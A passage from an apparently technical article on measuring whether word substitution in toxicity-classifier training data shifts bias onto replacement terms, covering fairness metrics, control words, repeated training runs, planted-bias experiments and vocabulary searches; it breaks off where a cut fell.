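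"Being" is not on the list, so it has no term of its own in any of these sums. If it also appears in none of the sentences, the classifier could flag every comment that contains it without changing the results.

A replacement term may also appear in the fixed part of a template. For example, "person", a frequent replacement in the WordNet scheme, appears in "I am a gay person, ask me anything". If the classifier learned to penalise "person", the scores of such sentences would rise for every identity term. If the false positive rate rose by 10 percentage points for each term, the overall rate would also rise by 10 points, and the equality difference would stay the same.

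Rewriting the input creates a similar problem. If a program changes all fifty terms to "person" before scoring, every term has the same false positive rate and the equality difference is zero, the best possible result. The difference would still be zero if the classifier flagged 40% of the harmless sentences, compared with 6.1% in the earlier example.

Dixon and colleagues acknowledged that their definition of bias depended on a hand-picked list of terms, and they hoped to automate the selection. A fixed list was less of a problem for their method, because adding harmless texts creates no replacement terms.

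### Correct rankings with inflated scores

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose two harmless comments containing the word "being" score 0.10 and 0.20, and two toxic ones score 0.80 and 0.90. After the substitution, the harmless comments score 0.55 and 0.65, and the toxic ones 0.92 and 0.97. The AUC is 1 both times, but at a threshold of 0.5 the classifier now flags both harmless comments. Garg and colleagues also point out in their survey that a high AUC among comments with a given term does not mean the classifier is free of bias.

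Borkan and colleagues therefore used average equality gaps alongside AUC. For harmless comments, the gap is the chance that a random harmless comment with the term scores higher than a random harmless comment from the rest of the data, minus 0.5. A gap of zero means neither group tends to score higher, and the maximum is 0.5.

They compared two versions of the Perspective API on Dixon and colleagues' template sentences. For "black", the newer version scored 1.0 on all three of their AUC measures, which compare harmless and toxic sentences with and without the term. Yet a harmless sentence with "black" outscored a harmless sentence without it 82% of the time, a gap of 0.32 from an even 50%. In the older version, two of the AUC measures were slightly lower, at 0.98 and 0.99, but the gap was also smaller, at 0.26. The newer version was therefore better at ranking toxic sentences above harmless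 ones, but more likely to give harmless sentences with "black" higher scores than those without it.

Pinned AUC can also change even if the classifier stays the same. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) shows that it is a weighted average of four AUCs. Each compares harmless sentences from either the term's sample or the general sample with toxic sentences from either one. In a balanced test set, the four AUCs have equal weight.

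To show the effect of an imbalance, the team randomly removed half of the harmless sentences containing "gay" from the test set. Pinned AUC for "gay" in the older version of the Perspective API rose from 0.87 to 0.91, which made that version look less biased. It was worst at ranking harmless sentences with "gay" below toxic sentences without it, with an AUC of 0.57. The removal cut the weight of that comparison from 25% to about 17%, which is enough to explain nearly all of the rise.

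Substitution changes the toxic share of texts that contain the replacement. In the earlier example of a rare replacement, that share rose from 10% to 58%, in a collection where 20% of all texts were toxic. If a developer edited the test comments in the same way and calculated pinned AUC for the replacement, the comparison most likely to reveal false positives would count for 35% of the result before the edit and 9% after it. The classifier could therefore seem to treat the replacement more fairly even while giving its harmless uses higher toxicity scores.

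### Single words, floors and averages

Pinned bias (PB) uses the scores themselves, so it avoids the problem with rankings. However, PB-asym ignores any score below 0.5, so a replacement term whose score rose from 0.05 to 0.49 would not add to it.

In Badjatiya and colleagues' results on the Wikipedia data, averaged embeddings reduced PB-asym for the identity terms to zero, but the terms' average score, calculated from PB-sym and PB-asym as before, rose from 0.41 to 0.45. Adding harmless texts looked worse by PB-asym but lowered the average to 0.37. Averaged embeddings usefully removed the highest scores but probably raised the scores of terms that had been low.

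Scores below 0.5 matter because people rarely post a single word. In a simple classifier such as logistic regression, each word multiplies the odds that a text is toxic by a fixed factor. If the score for "being" on its own rises from 0.05 to 0.20, the odds become 4.75 times as high. The same factor would raise the score of a harmless comment containing "being" from 0.30 to 0.67, well above the usual threshold, even though PB-asym for the word would stay at zero.

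A neural network combines words in more complex ways, and the error can go in either direction. A pretrained model might give "being" a low score on its own, which suits the verb, but still penalise the noun in "a being moved in next door".

Averaging can hide a change even when the individual scores are accurate. If the scores of fifty sensitive words each fall by 0.02 and the score of their one replacement rises by 0.40, the average over all 51 words falls by about 0.012, which looks like a small improvement. Testing the replacement terms as a separate set avoids this, but the two averages are then hard to compare, as they were in the survey. Badjatiya and colleagues caution that results for different word lists are generally not comparable.

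### Overall accuracy

As with "gay", errors on comments that contain a replacement term barely affect overall accuracy. Suppose a test set has 90,000 harmless and 10,000 toxic comments, and 500 of the harmless ones contain the replacement term. If the false positive rate for those 500 rises from 4% to 40%, the classifier flags 180 more harmless comments. Overall accuracy falls by 0.18 percentage points, and the false positive rate for all harmless comments rises from 4% to 4.2%.

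The results from Dixon and colleagues show that an overall measure can miss a change in bias, in their case a decrease. Adding harmless texts reduced the false positive equality difference by 29%, from 74.13 to 52.94. These figures are probably totals for the ten training runs, because fifty terms cannot add up to so much in one run. Average AUC on ordinary Wikipedia comments barely changed, from 0.960 to 0.959. It would probably also miss an equally large increase in bias for a few replacement terms.

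### How much the choice of test matters

Even small changes in a test's wording can affect the results. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on Wikipedia comments and tested it with five templates from Jigsaw's updated version of the test set by Dixon and colleagues. They also wrote 43 variations with similar meanings, such as "can be described as a" instead of "is a". With the same classifier and identity terms, the false positive equality difference fell from 7.69 to 5.78, and the false negative equality difference rose from 1.22 to 2.77.

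Researchers often do little to justify the words they test. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ungless and colleagues (2023), in *This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;*, audited 90 bias tests from 77 papers. In 71% of the tests, the researchers gave no reason for their choice of demographic terms, and in 20% they did not list the terms. Only 18% of the tests used anything beyond identity terms, pronouns and names to represent a group, so tests of this kind would be unlikely to include a word like "being". The audit covered tests of language models that generate text and excluded models fine-tuned as classifiers, so the percentages may not hold for toxicity classifiers.

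A method can also succeed on the words it targets and do worse on others. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, trained RoBERTa classifiers on labelled tweets and tried to make one of them rely less on swear words. The false positive rate for tweets with swear words fell from 64.7% to 43.7%, but the rate for tweets with harmless identity terms rose from 10.2% to 14.0%. The rise is uncertain because there were only three training runs, and results typically varied by over a percentage point between them. A test on swear words alone would have shown the improvement but not the possible rise.

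Another of their experiments shows that gains may not carry over to other data. They trained a new classifier on only the third of the training tweets that a classifier had found hardest to label correctly. On test tweets from the original collection, the false positive rate for African American English fell from 16.8% to 13.7%. They then ran both classifiers on 12,000 other tweets whose authors had stated their race. The original classifier flagged 12.61% of tweets by African American authors and 7.24% of those by white authors, a gap of 5.37 points, compared with 5.31 points for the new classifier. These tweets had no toxicity labels, so the comparison assumes that both groups write toxic tweets equally often.

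Correcting the labels worked better. Zhou and colleagues used the language model GPT-3 to rewrite tweets labelled toxic from African American English into white-aligned English. If a classifier judged the new version harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to harmless. This reduced the false positive rate for African American English to 12.7% and the gap between authors to 3.67 points.

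The classifier released from this work did badly on a different test. Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024), in *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, used 333 templates from HateCheck, a set of test sentences for hate speech classifiers, and filled each with the names of seven groups. They subtracted the template's median score from each sentence's score to isolate the effect of the group's name. The classifier's developers had trained it to reduce bias, but it showed the largest effect of the five models compared. Its scores for sentences about Black people averaged 33.9 points above the median on a 100-point scale.

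That does not prove that the debiasing backfired. The label correction targeted dialect, not group names, and Jin and colleagues did not test an untreated version of the same classifier. The classifier's scores also tended to lie close to 0 or 1, which makes differences between groups larger. The result does show that success on one test of bias is a poor guide to success on another. The HateCheck comparison would also miss an equal rise in the scores for all seven groups, because the differences from the median would not change.

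### The case for testing the original words

There are still good reasons to test the original words. Unfair scores for "muslim" or "gay" affect people who already face abuse, and the substitution was meant to help them. A developer with time for only one test should probably check whether it did so. A small rise in the score for "being" could be acceptable if the score for "muslim" fell a lot, especially if the rise caused few false positives.

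With input rewriting, both words get the same score, so a test of the original word also covers the replacement. A high score for "muslim" would then reveal an association with "person" even if the developer never thought to test that word.

A test on the original words covers the replacement only in sentences written for those words. In the survey's experiment, "state" replaced "want", "hate" and "freedom", among others. The rewritten test sentences might include "I state a cup of tea", which nobody would write, but would never include "she works for the state". The classifier could treat these two uses differently, and only its treatment of the second would affect people who use "state" naturally.

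Borkan and colleagues found a similar limitation with identity terms. They had people label the groups mentioned in 450,000 real comments, and the labelers caught phrases like "same-sex marriage" that a list of terms would miss. Both versions of the Perspective API showed more bias on the real comments than on the template sentences. Natural uses of "being", "person" or "state" are at least as varied as mentions of identity groups, and a test built from the original words includes none of them.

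## Testing the replacement terms directly

A direct test for bias shift scores the replacement terms, as Garg and colleagues did, but also uses control words, repeated training runs and real sentences, which their experiment lacked. Researchers have used each of these in other studies of bias, but nobody appears to have combined them to test word substitution.

### Setting up the comparison

A developer could proceed as follows:

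1. List the sensitive words, their replacement terms and a set of control words.
2. Train one classifier on the original texts and another on the edited texts, with the same settings and random seed. Repeat this with at least ten seeds.
3. Run every classifier on the test texts twice, once as people wrote them and once with the substitution applied.
4. For each set of words, record how many harmless texts each classifier flags and how many toxic ones it misses.

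This gives four combinations for each seed:

| Training texts | Test texts | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | The starting point |
| Original | Rewritten | The effect of rewriting alone |
| Edited | Unchanged | What users get if the developer edits only the training data |
| Edited | Rewritten | What users get with input rewriting |

The untreated classifier is also worth testing on rewritten input, because Harris and colleagues found with reworded tweets that a milder word can lead to a harsher label even without retraining. For ordinary uses of a replacement term, the developer can skip the rewritten texts, because the program doesn't change a comment that contains "being" but no sensitive word.

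A good control word for "someone" would be about as common, occur about as often in toxic texts, and have a similar score before the substitution. "Anyone" might do. A very close synonym is riskier, because a classifier that learns to penalise "being" may also penalise "creature", and subtracting that rise would hide part of the shift. A word like "mosque" is a poor control because it may gain weight once "muslim" is gone. Using about twenty controls for each replacement term limits the effect of one bad choice and lets the developer see how far the scores of untouched words typically move.

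### Subtracting the change on control words

The estimate of the shift is the change on the replacement terms minus the change on the control words:

shift = (R_after − R_before) − (C_after − C_before)

R is the false positive rate for harmless texts that contain a replacement term, and C is the same rate for harmless texts that contain a control word. "Before" and "after" refer to the classifiers trained on the original and the edited texts.

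Here is an example with invented figures, for a site where a million messages include 2,000 harmless uses of the original words and 40,000 harmless uses of the replacement terms:

| Word set | Rate before | Rate after | Harmless messages | False flags before | False flags after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original words | 30% | 8% | 2,000 | 600 | 160 |
| Replacement terms | 5% | 14% | 40,000 | 2,000 | 5,600 |
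| Control words | 5% | 6% | – | – | – |

The rate rose by 9 points for the replacement terms and by 1 point for the control words, so the shift is 8 points. False flags across the first two sets rose from 2,600 to 5,760, although a test on the original words alone would show a large improvement, from 30% to 8%.

The total number of false flags rises because the replacement terms are twenty times as common as the original words. The substitution prevents 440 false flags on harmless messages that contain an original word, but a rise of only 1.1 percentage points in the false-flag rate for the replacement terms would cancel that gain (440 ÷ 40,000). This count treats all false flags as equally harmful. A site might reasonably give more weight to the 440, since they concern groups that people often attack, but it would have to weight them roughly eight times as heavily as the others for the substitution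 to have a net benefit.

### Why one training run is not enough

Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Your fairness may vary*, fine-tuned more than a dozen pretrained language models to detect toxic text and repeated the training with different random seeds. They compared texts that mention religion with texts that do not on the share of toxic texts caught and the share of harmless texts flagged, and took the larger of the two differences. On a dataset of social media posts, this difference ranged from 0.11 to 0.30 across seeds for one model, DeBERTa-large. The model's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on toxic and on harmless texts, stayed between 0.79 and 0.80.

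On data like these, a shift of 8 points from a single pair of classifiers would mean little. The gap varied less on a much larger dataset of comments on news articles, but still by up to 5 points, which is more than half of that shift.

Pairing the runs helps separate a treatment's effect from chance variation. In *The MultiBERTs* (2021), Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues pretrained 25 copies of the language model BERT from different seeds and used them to study a treatment for gender bias in a system that identifies whom a pronoun refers to. Their measure of bias, a correlation between the system's errors and the share of women in each occupation, ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 across the untreated copies and from 0.0 to 0.4 across the treated ones. With only one copy of each, chance could easily have hidden or exaggerated the effect. But each treated copy came from a particular untreated one, and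 comparing these pairs showed an average fall of 0.162 (p = 0.001).

The team calculated such a p-value by randomly sampling seeds and test examples, both with replacement, and using the same draw for the treated and untreated models. They computed the difference, repeated the procedure 1,000 times, and took the share of repetitions in which the difference had the wrong sign as the p-value. Resampling only the seeds can make an uncertain difference look convincing. In another comparison, of two versions of the treatment, p was 0.005 when they resampled only the seeds but 0.132 when they resampled seeds and examples together.

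A test for bias shift could use the same procedure, recomputing the shift at each repetition. The middle 95% of the results would give a range of plausible values, but only for the replacement terms tested. Three terms like "being", "someone" and "state" are too few to support conclusions about hypernyms in general. For that, a developer would have to test dozens of hypernyms and resample the words as well.

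### Which texts to test on

Scoring single words is the easiest test to run, and a large rise in the score for "being" would be a good reason to look further. Template sentences are closer to real use, but the existing sets have slots for identity terms, so a developer would need new templates that make sense with both the replacement terms and the controls.

A third option is to take real comments and change one word. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, selected 1,000 comments from each of four online sources, all containing "he", "she" or a similar pronoun, and put the names of controversial public figures in place of the pronoun. For each name n, they averaged the change in score over all comments x:

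average of f(x with n) − f(x)

On Reddit comments, some names raised the toxicity score by more than 0.03 on average and others lowered it by almost 0.02. Although these average changes were small, the swaps often changed the classifier's decisions. Of the comments it flagged in at least one version, with the pronoun or with the name, it flagged roughly 10% to 40% in only one, depending on the threshold. The swaps also tended to change low scores more than high ones, so a suspect word is likely to make the most difference in harmless comments.

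To test for bias shift, the developer would take comments with "someone" and swap in "anyone" or "somebody" wherever the sentence still works. Any difference in score then comes from the word, and the developer would check whether that difference grew after the substitution. Some swaps change the meaning, so a person should read at least a sample of the pairs. Prabhakaran and colleagues give the example of "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi", which ought to get different scores.

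Matched sentences isolate the effect of the word, but the false flags users will get depend on how people use it. To measure these false flags, the developer needs natural, harmless comments that contain a replacement term and no sensitive word. Borkan and colleagues published 1.8 million comments with human toxicity labels, about 8% of them toxic, and the collection should include plenty of uses of "someone" and "person". They found more bias in comments under 100 characters than in comments of all lengths, so short comments deserve separate figures.

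Using more comments also makes the measured rate more precise. A rate of 14% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way with 100 harmless comments, and about 2 points with 1,000.

### Swapping one word in hate speech templates

A recent study of identity terms shows how much a one-word swap can reveal in systems with high overall accuracy. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, prompted four large language models to label texts as hateful or not. They used 421 templates from HateCheck, 325 of them hateful and 96 harmless, and filled each with the names of the same seven groups. On the benchmark as a whole, the models' balanced accuracy was between 0.953 and 0.966. Yet changing only the name of the group changed the verdict on a noticeable share of the hateful templates for three of the four:

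| Model | Hateful templates with changed verdicts |
|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 10.5% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 6.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 2.2% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.9% |

Many of the errors concerned women. Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than identical statements about other groups. It labelled "I really can't stand trans people like you" as hateful, but described the same sentence about women as personal dislike. Adding a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic reduced the gap only to 6.7 points, a change that could be due to chance.

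Comparing groups within templates also corrected a misleading result. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. On the templates that all seven groups share, the excess for Black people was only 3.6 points. Much of the original gap came from sentences with reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. Comments with "being" may likewise differ in topic or tone from comments with a control word, which is another reason to use matched sentences alongside natural ones.

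Wang and Song did not study substitution, and nobody edited the models' training data between tests. But their measure, the excess error of one group over the others in the same template, needs only a small change to work for a replacement term a and a set of control words:

excess error of a = average over templates of [error with a − average error with the control words]

The error with a single word is 1 if the classifier gets the sentence wrong and 0 otherwise. The bias shift is the excess error after the substitution minus the excess error before it. With the invented figures, this is (14 − 6) − (5 − 5) = 8 points, the same estimate as before but calculated in a different order.

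The templates would need more work. HateCheck's hateful sentences attack particular groups, and with "being" in the slot they would no longer clearly be hate speech. The harmless sentences are also written for group names. There are only 96 of them, so one changed classification would move the error rate by about one percentage point. A developer would want several hundred new sentences in which words such as "person", "adult" and "neighbour" all fit.

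### Keeping the senses of a word apart

"Being" is a noun in "human being" and a verb in "being late", and a classifier may treat them differently. A test that pools the two senses can hide a large change in one of them. Suppose that 2% of harmless comments with "being" use the noun. If the false positive rate for those comments rises from 5% to 55% and the rate for the others stays at 5%, the combined rate rises only to 6%.

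The remedy is to sort the test comments by sense and report each group separately. Software that labels parts of speech can separate the noun "being" from the verb reasonably well, but "state" needs finer sorting because it is a noun both when it means a government and in "state of mind". Each sense also needs its own controls, since "getting" could serve for the verb "being" but not for the noun. Swaps that ignore the difference produce nonsense, and Garg, Perot and colleagues note the same problem for identity terms with more than one meaning.

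Even "human being" may be too narrow a test term. The edited training texts contain phrases like "a being moved in next door", without "human", so a classifier could penalise "being" on its own but not the familiar phrase "human being". Testing both would show whether an association exists and whether it affects anything that people commonly write.

### Missed abuse, and three kinds of AUC

The test also needs toxic comments, with and without the words in question, because a classifier that flags nothing has a false positive rate of zero for every word. The fall from 30% to 8% on the original words would be much less impressive if the classifier now missed twice as much abuse containing those words. That could easily happen when the substitution removes words like "hate". A replacement term can also make a classifier too lenient if the words it replaces come mainly from harmless texts.

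For a test that does not depend on the threshold, Borkan and colleagues defined three versions of AUC, which differ in whether the harmless and toxic texts contain the word:

| Measure | Harmless texts | Toxic texts |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | With the word | With the word |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | With the word | Without the word |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | Without the word | With the word |

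Here, "positive" means toxic, and the "background" is the texts that don't contain the word. Unlike pinned AUC, the three measures don't depend on what share of the test texts containing the word are toxic.

BPSN AUC is the measure to watch when a classifier starts treating a replacement term as a sign of toxicity. In the earlier example, the scores of two harmless comments with "being" rose to 0.55 and 0.65, but subgroup AUC stayed at 1. If two toxic comments without the word score 0.60 and 0.90, BPSN AUC falls from 1 to 0.75, because the harmless comment at 0.65 now scores higher than the toxic one at 0.60. BNSP AUC would fall only if the classifier started scoring abusive comments that contain the word too low.

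Borkan and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated data:

| Simulated change in scores for texts with the word | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small rise | 1.0 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| Large rise | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1.0 |
| Large fall | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.77 |

It also appeared in a real system, the first version of the Perspective API, where "homosexual" had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 and a BNSP AUC of 1.0, but a BPSN AUC of 0.43. A BPSN AUC of 0.43 is worse than random, because it means a harmless sentence with "homosexual" was usually scored as more toxic than a toxic sentence without it.

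BPSN AUC barely changes for a small rise, as the first row of simulated results shows. The average equality gap is more sensitive. It was 0.42 for the same rise, close to its maximum of 0.5, so a developer should report it as well. With either measure, the developer still needs the control words, and again estimates the shift as the change on the replacement terms minus the change on the controls.

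### Planting a bias on purpose

Nobody knows in advance how large the shift should be for real words, so it is hard to tell whether a test works. An experimenter can get around this by planting an association in the training data. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) did this in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* to check methods that explain a classifier's decisions. They copied examples from real datasets, including Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, inserted invented symbols at random positions, and set each label according to the symbol. The copies made the training data 20% larger.

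They then checked that the classifiers had learned the rule. On new texts containing the symbols, classifiers trained on the mixed data were right at least 99.7% of the time, while those trained only on the original data were right 50% of the time, no better than chance. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by 0.6 points or less on average.

For bias shift, the association should be partial, as it is for real words. Suppose that 10% of the comments in a collection are toxic. The experimenter inserts the invented word "blick" into 700 toxic and 300 harmless comments and leaves their labels alone. A second invented word, "dax", goes into other comments at the ordinary toxic share of 10%. The program then replaces every "blick" with "dax". Depending on how common "dax" was, the merged counts predict very different results:

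| Comments with "dax" before | Toxic share of "dax" after |
|---|---|
| 100 | 65% |
| 1,000 | 40% |
| 10,000 | 15% |

A third invented word, "wug", serves as the control and is not part of the substitution. It appears as often as "dax" did before the substitution, and the same share of the comments containing it, 10%, are toxic. To measure the shift, the experimenter takes harmless comments that were not in the training data, inserts "dax" and then "wug" into each one, and compares the false positive rates for the two words.

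Two checks come first. A classifier trained with "blick" still in place should penalise it, since otherwise there is no bias to move. The second check is to plant "blick" at a toxic share of 10%, in which case the test should show no shift after the substitution. If it does show one, the test is faulty.

The experimenter should add the invented words to a pretrained model's vocabulary as new symbols, as Bastings and colleagues did with theirs. Otherwise, the model may split "blick" into pieces that have their own associations. If the words are new symbols, any penalty on "dax" must come from the planted counts. The experimenter could then replace "dax" with "being" or "someone" to measure how much a word's existing meaning changes the result.

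The results would help to show how common a replacement term has to be before the classifier stops penalising it. They would not cover everything that happens with real words, because "blick" appears in random comments and so has no equivalent of "mosque" that could take over its association.

### What would count against a shift

A test for a shift must first show that the classifier was biased against the original words and that the substitution reduced this bias. The results would then count against a shift if the classifier's scores for the replacement terms changed no more than its scores for the control words. This would have to hold for each common meaning of the replacement terms, in both matched and natural sentences.

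To rule out a shift that would matter, the upper end of the plausible range for the change must be low enough to exclude a rise of that size. In the invented example, it must be below 1.1 points, the rise at which the extra false flags cancel the benefit. A statistically nonsignificant result is not enough, because with a handful of training runs the range might stretch from −5 to +7 points, which is compatible with both no shift and a serious one.

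If the replacement terms and the controls both rose by 9 points, the bias would not have shifted to the replacement terms specifically. Training on the edited texts would have made the classifier more likely to flag ordinary words in general, and users would still get the extra false flags.

The planted-bias experiment could give stronger evidence, because it can create the conditions most favourable to a shift. If a classifier penalised "blick" but treated "dax" no worse than "wug", even when 65% of the training comments with "dax" were toxic, that would be strong evidence against the conjecture for that type of classifier. If the penalty instead grew steadily as "dax" became rarer, that would support the count-based explanation. Neither result would rule out a shift to words outside all three sets.

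## Searching the whole vocabulary for new associations

A test with a fixed list of words can only find a shift to words on the list. Once "muslim" is gone from the training texts, a classifier may rely more on "mosque", on "being" and "mosque" together, or on a misspelling such as "muzlim" that the substitution program missed. To find such changes, a developer has to search the whole vocabulary, and preferably some combinations of words too. Searching the training texts takes little computation and needs no classifier, but the developer has to test the classifier to find out whether it uses the associations found in the texts.

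### Counting words in the edited texts

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, look for suspect words with a standard statistic that measures how far a word's link to a label exceeds what chance would produce:

z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is the number of texts that contain the word, p is the share of those texts that have the label, and p₀ is the share we would expect if the word and the label were unrelated. Gardner and colleagues assume that every label is equally likely. For toxicity, the share of all texts that are toxic is a more sensible p₀.

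In the earlier example of merged counts, 20% of all texts were toxic. Adding "mosque", with 60 toxic comments out of 80, gives these values:

| Word | Toxic share before | z before | Toxic share after | z after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive word | 70% of 400 | 25 | – | – |
| Common replacement | 10% of 1,600 | −10 | 22% of 2,000 | 2.2 |
| Rare replacement | 10% of 100 | −2.5 | 58% of 500 | 21 |
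| mosque | 75% of 80 | 12 | 75% of 80 | 12 |

The rare replacement has almost as high a z as the sensitive word had, while the common one barely stands out. Unlike pointwise mutual information (PMI), a common alternative, z takes account of how often a word occurs. PMI depends only on the ratio of p to the overall share, so a word that occurs once, in a toxic text, would rank above the rare replacement, even though that word's z would be just 2.

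However, z grows with the amount of data. In a collection ten times as large, the common replacement would have a z of 7.1, although its toxic share would still be only 2 points above average. A developer should therefore also look at the difference between p and p₀.

A high z in the data tends to go with a bias in the classifier. For each label in SNLI, the collection of sentence pairs with three labels, Gardner and colleagues took the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest, and gave them one at a time to a classifier trained on SNLI. The classifier's average probability for the label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the high-z words than for the low-z words. The difference was 2 points for a classifier trained on about a hundredth as much data.

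The row for "mosque" shows the main weakness of counting. The substitution does not change the word's figures, so counting cannot detect whether the classifier now gives the word more weight.

### Balanced words, unbalanced pairs

Combinations of words can be unbalanced even when each individual word is balanced. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) illustrates this with four training texts. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so every z is zero. A classifier can still get all four texts right by memorising the pairs, but it would then misjudge "not very good" because it had learned that "very good" is positive.

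A search for single words could also miss the pair "being" and "mosque". When Serrano and colleagues reweighted examples to balance single words, word pairs became more skewed, so a search after debiasing should include pairs.

Word pairs are difficult to search because there are so many of them. A vocabulary of 28,000 words has about 392 million possible pairs, most of which never occur, and those that do are often too rare to judge. If 20% of texts are toxic and a pair occurs in ten texts, the probability that all ten are toxic by chance is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. That would be convincing for a pair chosen in advance, but among hundreds of millions of candidates, some pairs could show this pattern by luck. Searching only for pairs that include a particular replacement term reduces the number of candidates to about 28,000.

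A developer should not try to balance every pair that the search finds. Schwartz and Stanovsky point out that balancing every combination of words, up to the length of the longest text, would leave a classifier with nothing to learn from. The pair "you" and "trash", for example, is useful to a classifier because the two words often make an insult together, though each is fairly harmless alone.

### Scoring every word again

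To search the classifier itself, the developer can reuse the single-word rule used to find the sensitive words. The developer applies it to two classifiers, one trained on the original texts and one on the edited texts, and ranks the vocabulary for each. Words that rank higher in the second list may have picked up the bias. The vocabulary should include words from the site's recent comments, since spelling variants may be missing from the training texts.

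Ranks alone can mislead. If 21 sensitive words drop from the top of the list to the bottom, every word that was below them moves up 21 places even if its score hasn't changed. The developer should sort the words by the change in score and use the ranks only as a guide.

This search takes little compute and would find an unexpected rise for "mosque" or "muzlim". But the classifier may treat a word differently in a sentence than on its own, a common weakness of single-word tests that Gardner and colleagues acknowledge in theirs.

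### Tracing wrongly flagged texts to particular words

Another approach starts with the classifier's mistakes in real texts. Feature attribution methods score each word in a text by its contribution to the classifier's decision. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* applies these methods to a BERT classifier trained on 5,000 of the tweets collected by Davidson and colleagues. The researchers computed attributions for the tweets it misclassified, then listed the words that most often ranked as important, excluding those in a hate speech lexicon.

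They also tried a variant that highlights important words in the training texts that most influenced each mistake. This would help detect bias shift. If a harmless comment containing "being" gets a high score, and the most influential training texts are edited ones with "being" highlighted, the developer can link the mistake directly to the substitution.

To check the suspects, the researchers replaced each one with BERT's symbol for a hidden word and counted how often the classifier's decision changed:

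| Hidden word | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|
| white | 33.3% |
| you | 13.6% |
| the | 12.7% |
| is | 12.5% |
| trash | 5.0% |
| random word | 1.8% |

"White" may rank where it does because of the phrase "white trash", which would make it another case where the pair matters more than the word. The percentages combine decisions that changed from toxic to harmless with those that changed from harmless to toxic. A developer looking for bias shift would need to separate the two.

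The method can only find words that cause mistakes in the validation set the developer supplies, and the researchers call the need for a good set their biggest caveat. If the set contains no harmless comments that use "being" as a noun, the method will not flag the word, however strongly the classifier penalises it.

### How far to trust attributions

Different attribution methods can contradict each other. Bastings and colleagues show a film review in which one method ranked the word "eastwood" as the most important and two others ranked it as the least important. When they planted symbols that determined the label, some popular versions of these methods often failed to rank the symbols at the top.

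The problem is worse when nobody knows what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted misleading signals in training data and found that three types of explanation were ineffective at revealing them to a user who did not already know about them. Feature attribution also sometimes indicated that a model relied on a misleading signal when it did not.

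The most relevant evidence on hate speech comes from *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), which compares 16 versions of attribution methods. For each text, the researchers replaced the group mentioned with another, such as "Muslim" with "Christian", and measured how much the classifier's score changed. They then checked whether the score changed more where an attribution method gave more importance to the group's name. For the best methods, it generally did. One of these, occlusion, removes a word and measures the change in the score, much like the masking test.

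Attributions also identified biased decisions better than language models did when prompted to judge the decisions. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, labeled only 86 of 4,000 decisions as biased, and those 86 were less biased on average than the rest.

However, attributions were unreliable for choosing the fairest of several classifiers. No attribution method consistently did as well as measuring the effect of swapping groups on a validation set. Wang and colleagues suggest that debiasing changes how attributions behave, which makes comparisons between default and debiased classifiers less reliable. This would also weaken before-and-after tests of bias shift. A higher attribution for "being" after the substitution is a reason to mask or swap the word and measure the effect on the score, but it does not establish a shift. The study also used a preset list of words for race, gender and religion,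 so its good results may not carry over to a search for words not already suspected of bias.

### A word's neighbours before and after training

Fine-tuning can also change which words a pretrained model treats as similar. In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) compare the words closest to a given word before and after fine-tuning. In one experiment, they removed every harmless comment with "people" from the training data. Before fine-tuning, the neighbours of "people" in RoBERTa included "women", "things" and "person". Afterwards they included "stupidity" and "idiots".

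The same happened to "Canada" without any manipulation. Its neighbours changed from "Spain" and "Australia" to words like "hypocrisy" and "stupid". Half of all comments in that sample were toxic, but 94% of those containing "Canada" were. Few people would have put "Canada" on a list of words to test.

To search a whole vocabulary, the team gives each word a score:

score = (1 / K) × Σ |f(neighbour i before) − f(neighbour i after)|

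K is the number of neighbours, here 100, and f is the probability of toxicity that a reference classifier assigns to a neighbour when it is given that neighbour alone. On a scale of 0 to 100, "people" scored 28.7 after training on the manipulated data and 2.8 after training on a random sample.

When they used the score to look for spurious words in unmanipulated toxicity data, human judges agreed that only half of the top ten words and 43% of the top fifty were spurious. The confirmed words included "witches" and "pitches", perhaps because they resemble a common insult. Badjatiya and colleagues had seen bias spread from "women" to "omen", so a search for bias shift should cover words with similar spelling as well as similar meaning.

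A developer could compare the neighbours of "being" in the pretrained model, a classifier trained on the original texts, and a classifier trained on the edited texts. If the word moved towards insults only in the classifier trained on the edited texts, the substitution would probably be the cause. But the method uses the pretrained model as its baseline, so it cannot detect associations from pretraining, as Chew and colleagues acknowledge. A change in neighbours also does not show how many harmless comments the classifier will flag.

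### Testing patterns with edited texts

*UNMASK*, released in August 2026, combines a search of the data with tests on the classifier, and can find patterns more complex than single words. It works as follows:

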